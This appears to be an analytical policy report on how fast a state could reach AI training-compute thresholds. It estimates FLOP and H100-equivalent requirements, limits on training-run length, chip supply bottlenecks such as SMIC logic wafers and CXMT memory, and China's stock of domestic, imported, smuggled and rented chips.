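| Grok 3 (2025) | 4.6 × 10^26 | 152,000 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 5 × 10^26 | 165,000 |
| Ten times Grok 4 | 5 × 10^27 | 1,650,000 |

Reaching the EU's threshold would take about $100 million worth of H100s, at the 2025 price of $500,000 for 16. A state with a sizeable AI industry could gather that many chips almost immediately.

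The figures in the right-hand column depend on the numerical precision the chips use. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice that with 8-bit numbers, which many developers now use for training. Switching to 8-bit would halve the number of chips needed for a Grok 4-sized run, to about 83,000, if utilisation stayed the same.

### The largest runs of 2026

Nobody appears to have published a documented estimate of training compute for any of the leading closed models of 2026. In September, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known run. That month OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and said the model came from its largest training run so far, which used more than 100,000 chips in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI gave no FLOP figure.

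The formula can give a rough estimate of the compute used to train GPT-6 Astra. Infobae's *OpenAI entrenó GPT-6 Astra con 100.000 GPUs* (2026) reported, without naming a source, that the training lasted 90 to 120 days. The chips were from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, each rated at about 2.5 times the speed of an H100. If 100,000 of them ran for that long at 35% utilisation, they performed between 7 and 9 × 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or up to 1.8 × 10^27 in 8-bit. The run may have been longer. *GPT 6*, a web page that tracks the model, reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on 12 March, almost six months before the release, that a model was already in training at the Texas site.

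The only other figure is a guess of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP, from the forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, for what is "probably" Anthropic's Mythos 5. The two calculations are independent, but neither is based on disclosed data.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects the next run to use 400,000 chips, according to PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used*. On the same assumptions, that run would use between 3 × 10^27 and 7 × 10^27 FLOP. A threshold of 5 × 10^26 FLOP is therefore probably below the largest runs of 2026, while 5 × 10^27 FLOP is probably above them and close to the next generation.

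### How long a run can last

A Grok 4-sized run takes about 16.5 million chip-days, so the number of chips falls in proportion as the run gets longer.

| Length of run | H100e needed for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|
| 30 days | 551,000 |
| 100 days | 165,000 |
| 180 days | 92,000 |
| 8.6 months | 63,000 |
| 1 year | 45,000 |

Developers have been making this trade. Epoch AI looked at 38 leading language models released since 2020 and found that training time had grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year. It expects the growth to stop when runs reach roughly nine months.

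*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) argues for a limit on the length of a training run. Suppose a developer wants the most effective training possible by a fixed deadline. If it waits before starting, it can use better chips and algorithms, but it has less time to train. When chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g, a short wait increases output by a fraction g per year waited and reduces it by a fraction 1/L, where L is the length of the run. The two effects balance when L = 1/g, so a longer run would achieve less than one that started later and ended at the same deadline.

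If only hardware improved, at 0.281 a year, the best length for a training run would be about three and a half years, according to the derivation in *The longest training run*. Algorithms improve much faster, which shortens this. Sevilla and colleagues put the limit at 14 to 15 months in 2022. Epoch AI later estimated that each year hardware gets 1.35 times better for the same money and algorithms need a third as much compute. The combined rate is then g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 ≈ 1.4 a year, which gives a best length of 1/g, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's range is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

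This limit is economic and may not apply to a state in a breakout. If the threshold is a set number of FLOP, better algorithms don't reduce the compute needed to reach it, and a state that can't import new chips gains little by waiting for them. It could start at once and train for 18 months if nobody stopped it.

If the threshold is a named ability, a state may reach it sooner by delaying training. For example, a state's chips might need two years to train the model with today's methods. If algorithms improve threefold a year and its engineers can use the improvements, the state would finish four and a half months sooner by waiting nearly nine months and then training for eleven. An inspector who saw the chips doing other work during the wait could easily conclude that no breakout was under way.

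Some researchers doubt the limit even for companies. *Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested the model behind it against past training runs and judged two of the model's assumptions false. Most of the proposed limits were consistent with how long those runs had lasted, but the data did not support the model's account of how developers choose a run's length. Nine months is a reasonable planning figure for a company, but a weak guide to how long a run a determined government would tolerate.

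Extra chips can also shorten a training run only up to a point, because each step has to pass through the model in sequence. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the resulting delays would cap runs at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 FLOP, thousands of times larger than Grok 4. A state gathering chips for a run of today's size would have trouble keeping them all busy long before it reached that cap.

### Rising and falling thresholds

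Two trends change how much compute counts as enough. Training compute for frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a range of four to six. The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year on Epoch AI's central estimate, with a range of two to six.

Followers may save much more than that. Kimi K2.5 used roughly a tenth of GPT-5's compute within six months, which would come to a hundredfold saving a year if that pace continued. It probably won't, and one pair of models is weak evidence. But a follower knows that the goal is reachable, can read about methods that others discovered and may train on a stronger model's output. A tenfold fall in the compute needed each year seems a fair assumption for a fast follower.

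The next table starts from a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and gives the H100e needed to finish in 100 days.

| Years later | Frontier run, growing 5× a year | Fixed number of FLOP | Same ability, compute falling 3× a year | Same ability, compute falling 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 165,000 | 165,000 |
| 1 | 830,000 | 165,000 | 55,000 | 16,500 |
| 2 | 4.1 million | 165,000 | 18,000 | 1,700 |

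After two years, the frontier threshold is 225 times the threshold for a fixed ability, even at the slower rate of improvement. Threefold progress each year is like the uranium needed for a bomb falling from 25 kg to about 8 kg after one year and under 3 kg after two.

The frontier figures are somewhat too high if training runs keep getting longer. If training time keeps growing by 1.4 times a year, the number of H100e would need to grow only about 3.6 times a year to keep up, at least until runs reached their practical limit.

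A government could also raise the frontier suddenly. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, calculated that if the United States pooled its companies' chips and spent as large a share of its GDP on the project as it did on the Apollo programme at its peak, it could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4, and the run would occupy about 27 million H100e for 100 days.

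The most defensible way to set a threshold is probably to choose an ability, estimate the FLOP a competent follower would need to reach it this year, and update the estimate at least annually, because old thresholds quickly become outdated. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data centre in November 2026 had the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Using all its chips for one job at 35% utilisation, it would complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 11 days.

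### Compute outside the final run

Published figures for training compute usually cover only the final run, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* makes clear. Before that run, developers test methods in many smaller ones. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has said that a company wants to be sure it has the right algorithm before it commits to spending heavily.

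A final training run uses a small part of a leading developer's compute in a year, while experiments use a great deal. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 2.2 million. Roughly half of its compute that year went to research and training, and a Grok 4-sized run would have taken about 19 days on half of those chips. Epoch AI thinks that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

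It is uncertain how much of this experimental work a state would have to repeat. If its experiments took three times as much compute as the final run, it would need four times the chip-days of the final run alone, or about 660,000 H100e for 100 days instead of 165,000. A state that copied published methods might need far fewer, and it could do much of the work before anyone thought a breakout had begun. Some of the delay does not depend on chips. Berg and Ho point out that a large jump in scale requires trial runs done one after another, and that GPT-4.5 took longer and far more human effort than expected.

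Reinforcement learning also complicates the calculation. The commenter who doubted the rule about task length also argued that reinforcement learning uses chips much less fully than pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Another participant questioned this, asking why large enough batches would not keep the chips busy. If half of a 5 × 10^26 FLOP run were pre-training at 35% utilisation and half were reinforcement learning at 10%, the run would need about 370,000 H100e for 100 days, more than twice as many as the simple formula gives for the same FLOP total.

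Once the model exists, the state needs chips to run it (inference). It can use the training chips for this when the run ends, so inference adds nothing to the training time. But if the state must keep its existing AI services going during the run, the chips those services use are not available for training. At OpenAI, they were about half the total in 2025. The number of chips needed after training depends on what the state wants to do. A few copies of a model that finds software flaws might be enough for a spy agency, while replacing thousands of researchers would take many more. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of between 9 and 900 a year, depending on the level, so chips that could run a handful of copies at first might run hundreds within a year.

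## Which production step limits the supply of AI chips

Estimating how long a state would take to reach a threshold such as 165,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) requires knowing how many H100e its factories can add each month. That rate is the nearest counterpart to an enrichment plant's SWU a year, but no single unit covers chip factories' capacity, because making an AI chip takes three kinds of work and one cannot replace another. Ten thousand extra logic wafers a month add nothing to the supply of finished chips if there is no memory to put beside the processors.

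### The smallest of three supplies

The output of finished chips therefore depends on whichever of the three supplies runs out first:

H100e a month = min(L, M, K) × Y × P

- L is the number of chips a month for which there are enough logic dies: logic wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per chip.
- M is the number for which there is enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM): HBM wafers × working stacks per wafer ÷ stacks per chip.
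- K is the number of packages the assembly lines can start.
- Y is the share of those packages that work.
- P is the performance of one chip in H100e.

For example, the Ascend 950DT, the version of Huawei's 2026 chip that uses HBM, has two logic dies and four HBM stacks. Suppose SMIC, China's leading chip factory, gives it 6,000 wafers a month, each with 143 dies of which 35% work, and Chinese memory makers supply Huawei with 100,000 stacks a month, roughly what Epoch AI's estimates for 2026 imply. L is then about 150,000 chips, but M is only 25,000. If the packaging lines can keep up, 80% of packages work and each chip equals half an H100, the output is 10,000 H100e a month. Doubling the memory supply would double this output, but adding logic wafers would not increase it.

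When memory is short, chip designers can make a cruder version of the trade that an enrichment operator makes by changing the tails. They can put less memory beside each processor or use a cheaper kind, and Huawei has done both. Epoch AI thinks the 950DTs that Huawei ships in 2026 will have 96 GB of memory instead of the 144 GB the design allows, so the same amount of memory will supply 50% more chips.

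### Yield, performance and delay

The exponential fall in yield as dies get larger follows this formula:

die yield = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI uses one of Huawei's phone processors as an example. Its die measures 137 mm². If 70% of these dies worked, the same defects would leave only 12% of 800 mm² dies working. The larger dies are also fewer to a wafer, so a factory would get about 30 times as many good phone dies from the same wafers.

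A 70% yield at that size corresponds to about 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The next table uses this figure and a lower one, 0.1, for the dies in Huawei's two AI chips. It estimates the number of whole dies of area A on a round wafer of diameter d with a common approximation, πd²/4A − πd/√(2A), in which the second term subtracts dies cut off by the edge. Advanced factories use wafers 300 mm across.

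| Die | Whole dies per wafer | Good dies at 0.1 defects per cm² | Good dies at 0.26 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 665 mm² (Ascend 910C, 2025) | 80 | 41 | 14 |
| 400 mm² (Ascend 950, 2026) | 143 | 96 | 51 |

Each chip needs two dies, so one wafer is enough for 7 to 20 of the 2025 chips or 25 to 48 of the 2026 chips. SMIC does not publish its yields, and this uncertainty alone makes estimates of L vary by a factor of two or three.

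HBM production and packaging each have their own yield. Epoch AI assumes that 80% of Huawei's earlier Ascend packages worked. If each part has a 99% success rate, increasing the number of parts in a package from ten to twenty would cut the share of working packages from about 90% to 82%.

The performance term P depends on how the analyst measures it. Epoch AI normally compares chips on 8-bit arithmetic, which puts the 950 at about 0.5 H100e. Its predecessor, the 910C, has no native 8-bit mode, so Epoch AI compares it with the H100 on 16-bit arithmetic, which puts it at nearly 0.8. Comparing the 910C's 16-bit speed with the H100's 8-bit speed would put it at about 0.4, below the 950 rather than above it.

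Chips also take far longer to make than a centrifuge cascade takes to reach a steady state. Epoch AI assumes about five months between the start of work on a memory wafer and a finished Ascend chip. A government that doubled its wafer starts would therefore get no extra chips for about five months.

### Where the limit lies worldwide

Epoch AI estimates that four American designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon, used over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, measured by value. They used a similar share of CoWoS, the advanced packaging process of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, but only about 12% of the advanced logic dies produced.

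Most of the other advanced logic went into phones, PCs and networking equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* calls logic a softer constraint because an AI company that needed more wafers could outbid a phone maker for them. There were almost no buyers outside AI to outbid for HBM or CoWoS, because little besides AI chips uses them. Logic was still scarce, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* names all three as bottlenecks and says that demand has pressed on their supply since 2023.

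According to Epoch AI, memory rose from 52% to 63% of the four designers' spending on chip components between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging fell from 19% to 15%. Logic stayed at about 13 to 14%. This is consistent with memory becoming the tighter limit, but it is weak evidence, because spending on memory also rises when designers put more of it on each chip.

The step with the fewest suppliers does not necessarily limit output. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compared steps on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, the sum of the squares of suppliers' percentage shares, on which a monopoly scores 10,000. The machines that print the most advanced logic score 10,000, advanced packaging 8,100 and HBM 4,174. Yet logic limited output the least of the three in 2025, because a factory that already has its printing machines can keep using them. The index better indicates what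 a country would lose if its suppliers cut it off. The United States has already barred Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which make nearly all the world's HBM, from selling it to Chinese customers.

### China's logic wafers

SMIC is the only Chinese company that can mass-produce logic chips at the 7-nanometre level, the class of process used for Huawei's AI chips. The most cited estimates of its capacity come from SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that SMIC's advanced capacity would reach 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and called these figures conservative.

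SMIC's own figures can't confirm this. The Standard's *Chinese chipmaker SMIC increases prices on strong AI demand* (2026) reports that the company had a total capacity of 1.1 million 8-inch-equivalent wafers a month in the second quarter of 2026, including older processes. The 60,000 advanced wafers would be about 12% of that, since a 12-inch wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one. SMIC added capacity for 8,000 12-inch wafers a month during the quarter, but the report does not specify how much of that was for advanced chips.

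Patel and colleagues also wrote that SMIC would need at most 20,000 wafers a month to make millions of Ascend dies a month. They probably meant millions a year. Going by the table above, 20,000 wafers hold about 1.6 million dies of the 910C's size, and only 830,000 of them would work even at the better of the two yields. At 20,000 wafers a month, SMIC would get between 3.4 and 9.9 million good dies a year. The higher figure is close to what Huawei would need for five million 910Cs, about as many as Patel and colleagues thought it could make in 2026 with unlimited HBM.

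The main point still holds after the timescale is corrected. Huawei would need between 4,500 and 10,700 wafers a month to make the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects from it in 2026, assuming a packaging yield of 80%. That is 7 to 18% of SMIC's estimated advanced capacity of 60,000 wafers a month, and less if some of the dies came from Huawei's stock from TSMC. If SMIC used all of that capacity for the Ascend 950 for a year, and memory and packaging were unlimited, Huawei could make the equivalent of 7 to 14 million H100s.

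SMIC would not do that in normal times, because phone processors are smaller and more profitable at its yields, but a government in a hurry could order it to. Patel and colleagues point out that other Chinese phone companies can still have their processors made at TSMC, so the country would not run out of phones.

### China's memory

The main Chinese maker of HBM is CXMT, the country's largest producer of ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis estimates that CXMT was starting 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. It expects the monthly figure to reach 30,000 in 2026, 55,000 in 2027 and 100,000 in 2028.

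Epoch AI treats the SemiAnalysis figures as rates reached at the end of each year. If wafer starts rise steadily from 5,000 a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 a month at the end of 2026, CXMT starts about 86,000 wafers between January and July 2026. Wafers started later become chips in 2027 because of the five-month delay, and wafers from the last months of 2025 add at most another 25,000. Multiplying 30,000 by twelve would give 360,000 wafers for 2026, which is far too many. Epoch AI says that accounting for the gradual increase and the delay cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by a factor of four.

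CXMT has plenty of memory wafers, and its HBM lines take only about 9% of them in 2026. The difficulty is turning ordinary memory into HBM, which means drilling tiny vertical connections through each die, thinning the dies and stacking them. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT had not yet built the tooling to convert its ordinary lines in September 2025. They thought that with this tooling it could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year from less than half its wafers. A government can order logic wafers moved from phones to AI chips, but it can't redirect memory wafers to HBM until the extra tools are in place.

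Packaging seems to be less of a problem for China, because companies such as JCET, Tongfu and Huatian have packaged chips for foreign customers for decades. But nobody seems to have published an estimate of how many AI packages a month they could assemble, so K is the least certain of the three supplies. Epoch AI assumes that memory is the limit through 2028 and notes that if packaging or logic ran short first, its figures for domestic output would be upper bounds.

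### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI estimated Huawei's production from the number of chips each source of memory could support. The last column gives each group of chips in H100e, using Epoch AI's conversion rates.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 | Approximate H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | LPDDR, a cheaper and slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 | 340,000 |
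| Ascend 950DT | HBM from CXMT and a smaller Chinese maker, XMC | 240,000 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1.5 million | 880,000 |

The total of 880,000 includes chips that would be poor at training. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage at which a model reads a user's request, which takes a lot of arithmetic but little data movement. Its memory delivers 1.6 terabytes a second, against 4 for the 950DT. Patel and colleagues consider LPDDR unsuitable for leading language models trained with reinforcement learning. The chips with HBM account for about 500,000 H100e.

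Chips with Chinese-made HBM account for 120,000 H100e, about 0.5% of Nvidia's 23 million. This figure is the closest to what China could keep producing once its stockpile of foreign memory ran out. Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up the stockpile during 2026. Estimates of Huawei's output for a single year therefore vary by a factor of seven, depending on which chips the analyst counts.

Even the lowest figure depends on a forecast of CXMT's progress. Downing (2026), in *China's memory giants have a record year*, reported on 25 November that no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. CXMT was reportedly still in risk production of a generation called HBM3E, meaning that it was making early batches before fully proving its process. Huawei was shipping chips with its own brand of HBM but had not named the manufacturer. If the Chinese HBM did not arrive in 2026, Huawei's total would fall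 by about 14%, to 760,000 H100e. A delay would matter much more in later years, when Epoch AI expects most of the HBM to be Chinese.

Huawei is also designing its own HBM. It will present a paper on the design in February 2027, according to unwire.hk's *華為將發表客製化 HBM 論文 數據接腳是 HBM4 標準兩倍* (2026). The design has 4,096 data connections, twice as many as the current HBM4 standard. Huawei has not announced a mass production date or published the yield, so the design adds nothing to M for now.

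### How far the estimates agree

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI both put Huawei's 2025 production at about 800,000 chips. Their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent estimates would be, because Epoch AI takes its HBM wafer estimates from SemiAnalysis.

Estimates of China's HBM supply for 2026 differ. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about two million stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips, which use eight stacks each. They thought Huawei could not make even a million Ascends without more foreign memory. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese HBM would be enough for 240,000 Huawei chips, but of a type that needs only four stacks each. Allowing for packaging losses, that is about 1.2 million stacks for Huawei from CXMT and XMC together. The estimates differ partly because Epoch AI assumes that Huawei gets only 75% of CXMT's output and other Chinese designers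 get the rest.

A later and more independent count comes from IDC, a market research firm. In October 2026, Baptista and Pan reported in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* that Huawei had shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of the year, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, while Nvidia had shipped 678,000.

Huawei had shipped nearly twice as many chips in six months as SemiAnalysis expected from Chinese HBM in the whole year. The main reason is probably that SemiAnalysis had ruled out cheaper memory, while Huawei designed a chip around it. The remaining stockpile and the smuggled memory also helped. Any estimate based on the scarcest input has a serious weakness, because a determined manufacturer will look for a way to use less of that input.

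IDC's count fits Epoch AI's estimate reasonably well. To reach 1.5 million for the year, Huawei would have to ship about 930,000 chips in the second half, over 60% more than in the first. It seems to have managed a similar increase in 2025, when it shipped just over 300,000 in the first half and about 800,000 over the full year. Epoch AI also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million. But shipments don't measure production directly, since a chip shipped in January may have been made months earlier, and IDC's count does not distinguish chips by the memory they contain.

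The other Chinese designers account for a smaller share of computing power than of chips sold. T-Head, Cambricon, Kunlunxin and Hygon together held 19% of the Chinese market by units in the first half, compared with Huawei's 28%. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that the domestic chips sold so far amount to about 700,000 H100e from Huawei and 200,000 from everyone else, with a 90% range of 560,000 to 1.1 million for the total. Its Huawei figures come from Epoch AI, so they are not a separate check.

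Analysts disagree about which production step limits supply. In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (2026) regard SMIC's limited 7-nanometre capacity as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than the ability to design them. According to The Standard, SMIC's factories were 93.7% full in the second quarter of 2026, and the company was raising prices for its most sought-after capacity.

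Memory may limit the supply of some AI chips and logic dies the supply of others. Half of Huawei's 2026 output uses no HBM, and for those chips logic dies may well run out first. Fifteen companies competing for wafers can all be short even if SMIC could in principle make enough, because SMIC has other customers. For the chips best suited to training, the evidence is stronger that memory is the limit. Patel and colleagues note that when China asked Washington to relax export controls during trade talks, it asked about HBM, not lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

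Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, has admitted that the company's capacity is too small to meet demand even within China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei*, a Russian report, but he did not say which part of the supply chain was short.

### From scarce memory to weak chips

Epoch AI expects the reasons for Huawei's lag behind Nvidia to change by 2028. It splits the gap in output into two factors, how much usable HBM each company has and how much compute each gets per gigabyte. For Huawei, it counts only Chinese-made HBM.

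| | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's advantage in usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Nvidia's advantage in total compute | About 200 times | About 100 times |

The first factor shrinks as CXMT and XMC expand and their yields improve, while the second grows because Nvidia is moving to much faster chips that Huawei's manufacturers can't match. Epoch AI's figures for 2028 are uncertain, partly because Nvidia has not decided how much memory its next chips will have.

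In Epoch AI's model, HBM is still the smallest of the three supplies in 2028 and still limits Huawei's output, so more memory would mean more chips. Only the explanation for the gap with Nvidia changes. A breakout estimate depends on Huawei's own output, not on the gap. With Chinese HBM alone, that output would grow about eightfold in two years, from 120,000 H100e to just under a million, while the gap with Nvidia would only halve.

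If HBM is the limit, Huawei's total compute would grow less than the speed of each chip. The company plans to double performance with each of its next two generations, so the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, would be about four times as fast as the 950. ServerNews reports that it will have 288 GB of memory, three times as much as the 96 GB version of the 950DT. A fixed supply of HBM would therefore yield only about a third more H100e if used in the 970 instead of that 950DT.

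Huawei's faster schedule will likewise raise output only if its next chip, the Ascend 960, gets more compute from the available memory. In September 2026, Huawei announced two versions of the chip for the first and third quarters of 2027 (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The version for training will arrive three quarters ahead of schedule (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026).

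Huawei could choose to put less memory beside each processor, as it has with the 950DT. But it would need more logic for every gigabyte, and SMIC can't supply that by shrinking transistors, because its next process will be only about 20% denser than its current one. Huawei would have to use larger dies or more of them, which would take more wafers per chip, lower die yields and put more parts that can fail in each package. Past some point, SMIC's wafers or the packaging lines would limit production.

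Ma (2026) reports in *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles* that SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, expects capacity to be severely short in 2027. After mid-2028, he thinks the supply of AI memory may roughly match demand while computing chips remain scarce. He has some interest in saying so, because SMIC sells logic wafers. If he is right, logic production would become the limiting step, and an analyst who kept counting HBM wafers after 2028 would overestimate how many chips China could make.

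## Chips already held, new factories and the chance of detection

Iran's breakout time in May 2025 was short largely because of the uranium it had already enriched. Chips that a state already owns shorten compute breakout time in the same way. At the end of 2025, China probably had about twelve times the 165,000 H100-equivalents (H100e) needed for a 100-day training run the size of Grok 4's.

### Chips in China

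ChinaTalk estimated China's compute by adding up chips from each source. The table uses ChinaTalk's figures for every source except smuggled chips, for which it uses a higher and more detailed estimate from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Source | H100e around the end of 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
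| Smuggled chips | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |
| Total in China | About 2 million | |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million |

Legal imports are the best documented, because the sellers are public companies that report their revenue. Nearly half of the legally imported computing power came from 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market with about 15% of the arithmetic power of its H200. The H20 has fast memory and is good at answering users' queries, but it adds little to a training run. Huawei's older chips, which account for most of the Chinese-designed total, lack the 8-bit floating-point mode that many developers use for training. In a run that used this mode, they would provide only about half the computing power listed in the table.

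The number of smuggled chips is the least certain part of China's chip stock. One of Epoch AI's two estimates adds up the diverted or missing chips described in court cases and press investigations, which come to nearly 300,000 H100e. Two cases make up about nine tenths of that total. In one, employees of the American server maker Supermicro allegedly diverted servers worth $2.5 billion. In the other, about 50,000 chips seem to be missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company. Most of these allegations are unproven, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

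Epoch AI then had to guess how much smuggling had escaped notice. It assumed that outsiders had detected about a quarter, partly because tax evasion is detected at roughly that rate, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e. The other method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each handled, and gave 700,000. Epoch AI combined the two into its median of 660,000. A single case can change such estimates considerably. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 alone rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e when the Supermicro allegations became public.

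As a cross-check, ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese companies would need about 2.8 million H100e to train and run their models, almost the same as its count of chips, which includes rented ones. But ChinaTalk says the second estimate involves more guesswork, and both are so uncertain that the match may be luck. One reader pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1.59 million petaFLOP/s at the end of 2025. That is about 1.6 million H100e if the figure refers to 16-bit arithmetic, and half as much if it refers to 8-bit.

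Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 880,000 H100e would bring the total in China to about 2.9 million by the end of the year, not counting any chips smuggled in 2026. Of these, about 600,000 H100e are H20s and Ascend 950PRs, which are better suited to running models than to training them.

A government could not simply switch the rest to one training run. Iran kept its uranium as a gas that any of its cascades could use, but China's chips are of many types and belong to many companies. A large run needs tens of thousands of compatible chips with fast links between them. Some of the smuggled chips are probably in small clusters, since one seller told the *New York Times* that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time. According to ChinaTalk, Nvidia would not service a cluster of smuggled chips if it broke down. Only chips already installed in large clusters would shorten a breakout immediately,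 and there is no public count of these.

### Rented chips and a stockpile in Hong Kong

Chinese companies also rent a great deal of compute abroad. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimated the amount at between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is all the compute that cloud companies could have rented out, excluding the chips that American AI developers use. The lower figure comes from reported deals, and King thinks the true amount is probably close to it. In one such deal, Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). That is about 37,500 H100e.

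Chinese developers can probably use chips in other countries for large training runs, although ChinaTalk doubts this on the grounds that signals take too long to travel. During training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data centre, so the distance to the customer matters little. Carnegie also reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in South-East Asian data centres. A commenter who disagreed with the ChinaTalk article thought China's own limits on sending user data abroad were a bigger obstacle.

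Rented chips shorten breakout time immediately, but only while their owners allow access. Renting was generally legal under American rules in May 2026, and many Chinese customers had contracts for five to seven years. In November, Washington moved to block chips rented abroad as well as smuggled ones, according to the newsletter article *AI* (Parekh, 2026). An estimate that included a million rented H100e in the spring might have to leave out most of them by the end of the year, although China had lost none of its own chips.

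Another large stock is physically much closer. About 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in early November 2026, according to unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so this is about 600,000 H100e. Huawei's total 2026 output of chips with high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is only about 500,000. Washington had allowed sales to approved customers, but Beijing was holding up large imports to avoid relying on American technology, though several big internet companies had each received about 10,000.

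China's government could therefore add about a fifth to its usable stock by changing its own import policy. Running the 600,000 chips, at 700 watts each, would still take about 840 megawatts because, according to Epoch AI, a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Unless existing data centres had that much spare power, many of the chips could not be used immediately.

### Stored dies, memory and tools

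Chip parts take longer to turn into computing power than finished chips do. Patel and colleagues estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, in violation of export controls. They also estimated that China had acquired 13 million stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips.

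Samsung shipped seven million of those stacks in December 2024, in the month between Washington announcing new limits on HBM and enforcing them. At eight stacks a chip, that was enough for about 875,000 Ascend 910Cs. Before packaging losses, these would amount to about 670,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

Stored parts can't train a model, but they let a manufacturer skip the slowest stages of production. A new memory wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished chip, while a finished memory stack needs only packaging and testing. If Epoch AI is right that Huawei used up its foreign parts during 2026, most of this stock has now become chips, and counting both the parts and the chips would count the same computing power twice.

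Chinese chipmakers have also stockpiled tools. Patel and colleagues say that CXMT, China's main memory maker, bought years' worth of tools in 2024 because it expected the US government to blacklist it. Tools are a step further back in production than parts, since they add to a factory's monthly output rather than to the stock of chips.

### How the stock ages

Enriched uranium hardly changes in storage, because uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, but a stock of chips shrinks as chips fail. ChinaTalk's total does not subtract chips that had burnt out, so it is somewhat too high. If 5% of chips failed each year, a rate assumed here for illustration, 14% of a stock would have failed after three years and 23% after five.

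Older chips also become less convenient to use. Before October 2023, China bought about 320,000 A100s and A800s, which equal only about 100,000 H100e. A run on these chips would need three times as many as a run on H100s, and more cabling to connect them. Some of the A100s are now up to six years old.

How quickly a stock of chips loses value depends on the threshold. If the threshold is a fixed number of FLOP, the stock loses value only as chips fail. If the threshold is the compute used in the current frontier training run, which has been growing about fivefold a year, then after one year the same chips provide only about a fifth as large a share of it.

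### How long new capacity takes

At its 2026 rate, Huawei would need more than two years to make as many H100e as China held at the end of 2025. New factories therefore matter less for a training run of today's size than for larger or later ones. Epoch AI estimated how long the main kinds of expansion take:

| New capacity | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Data centre for hundreds of thousands of chips | 1–2 years |
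| Very large power plant | 2–3 years |
| Major upgrade of an existing chip factory | About 2 years |
| New cutting-edge chip factory | 4–5 years |

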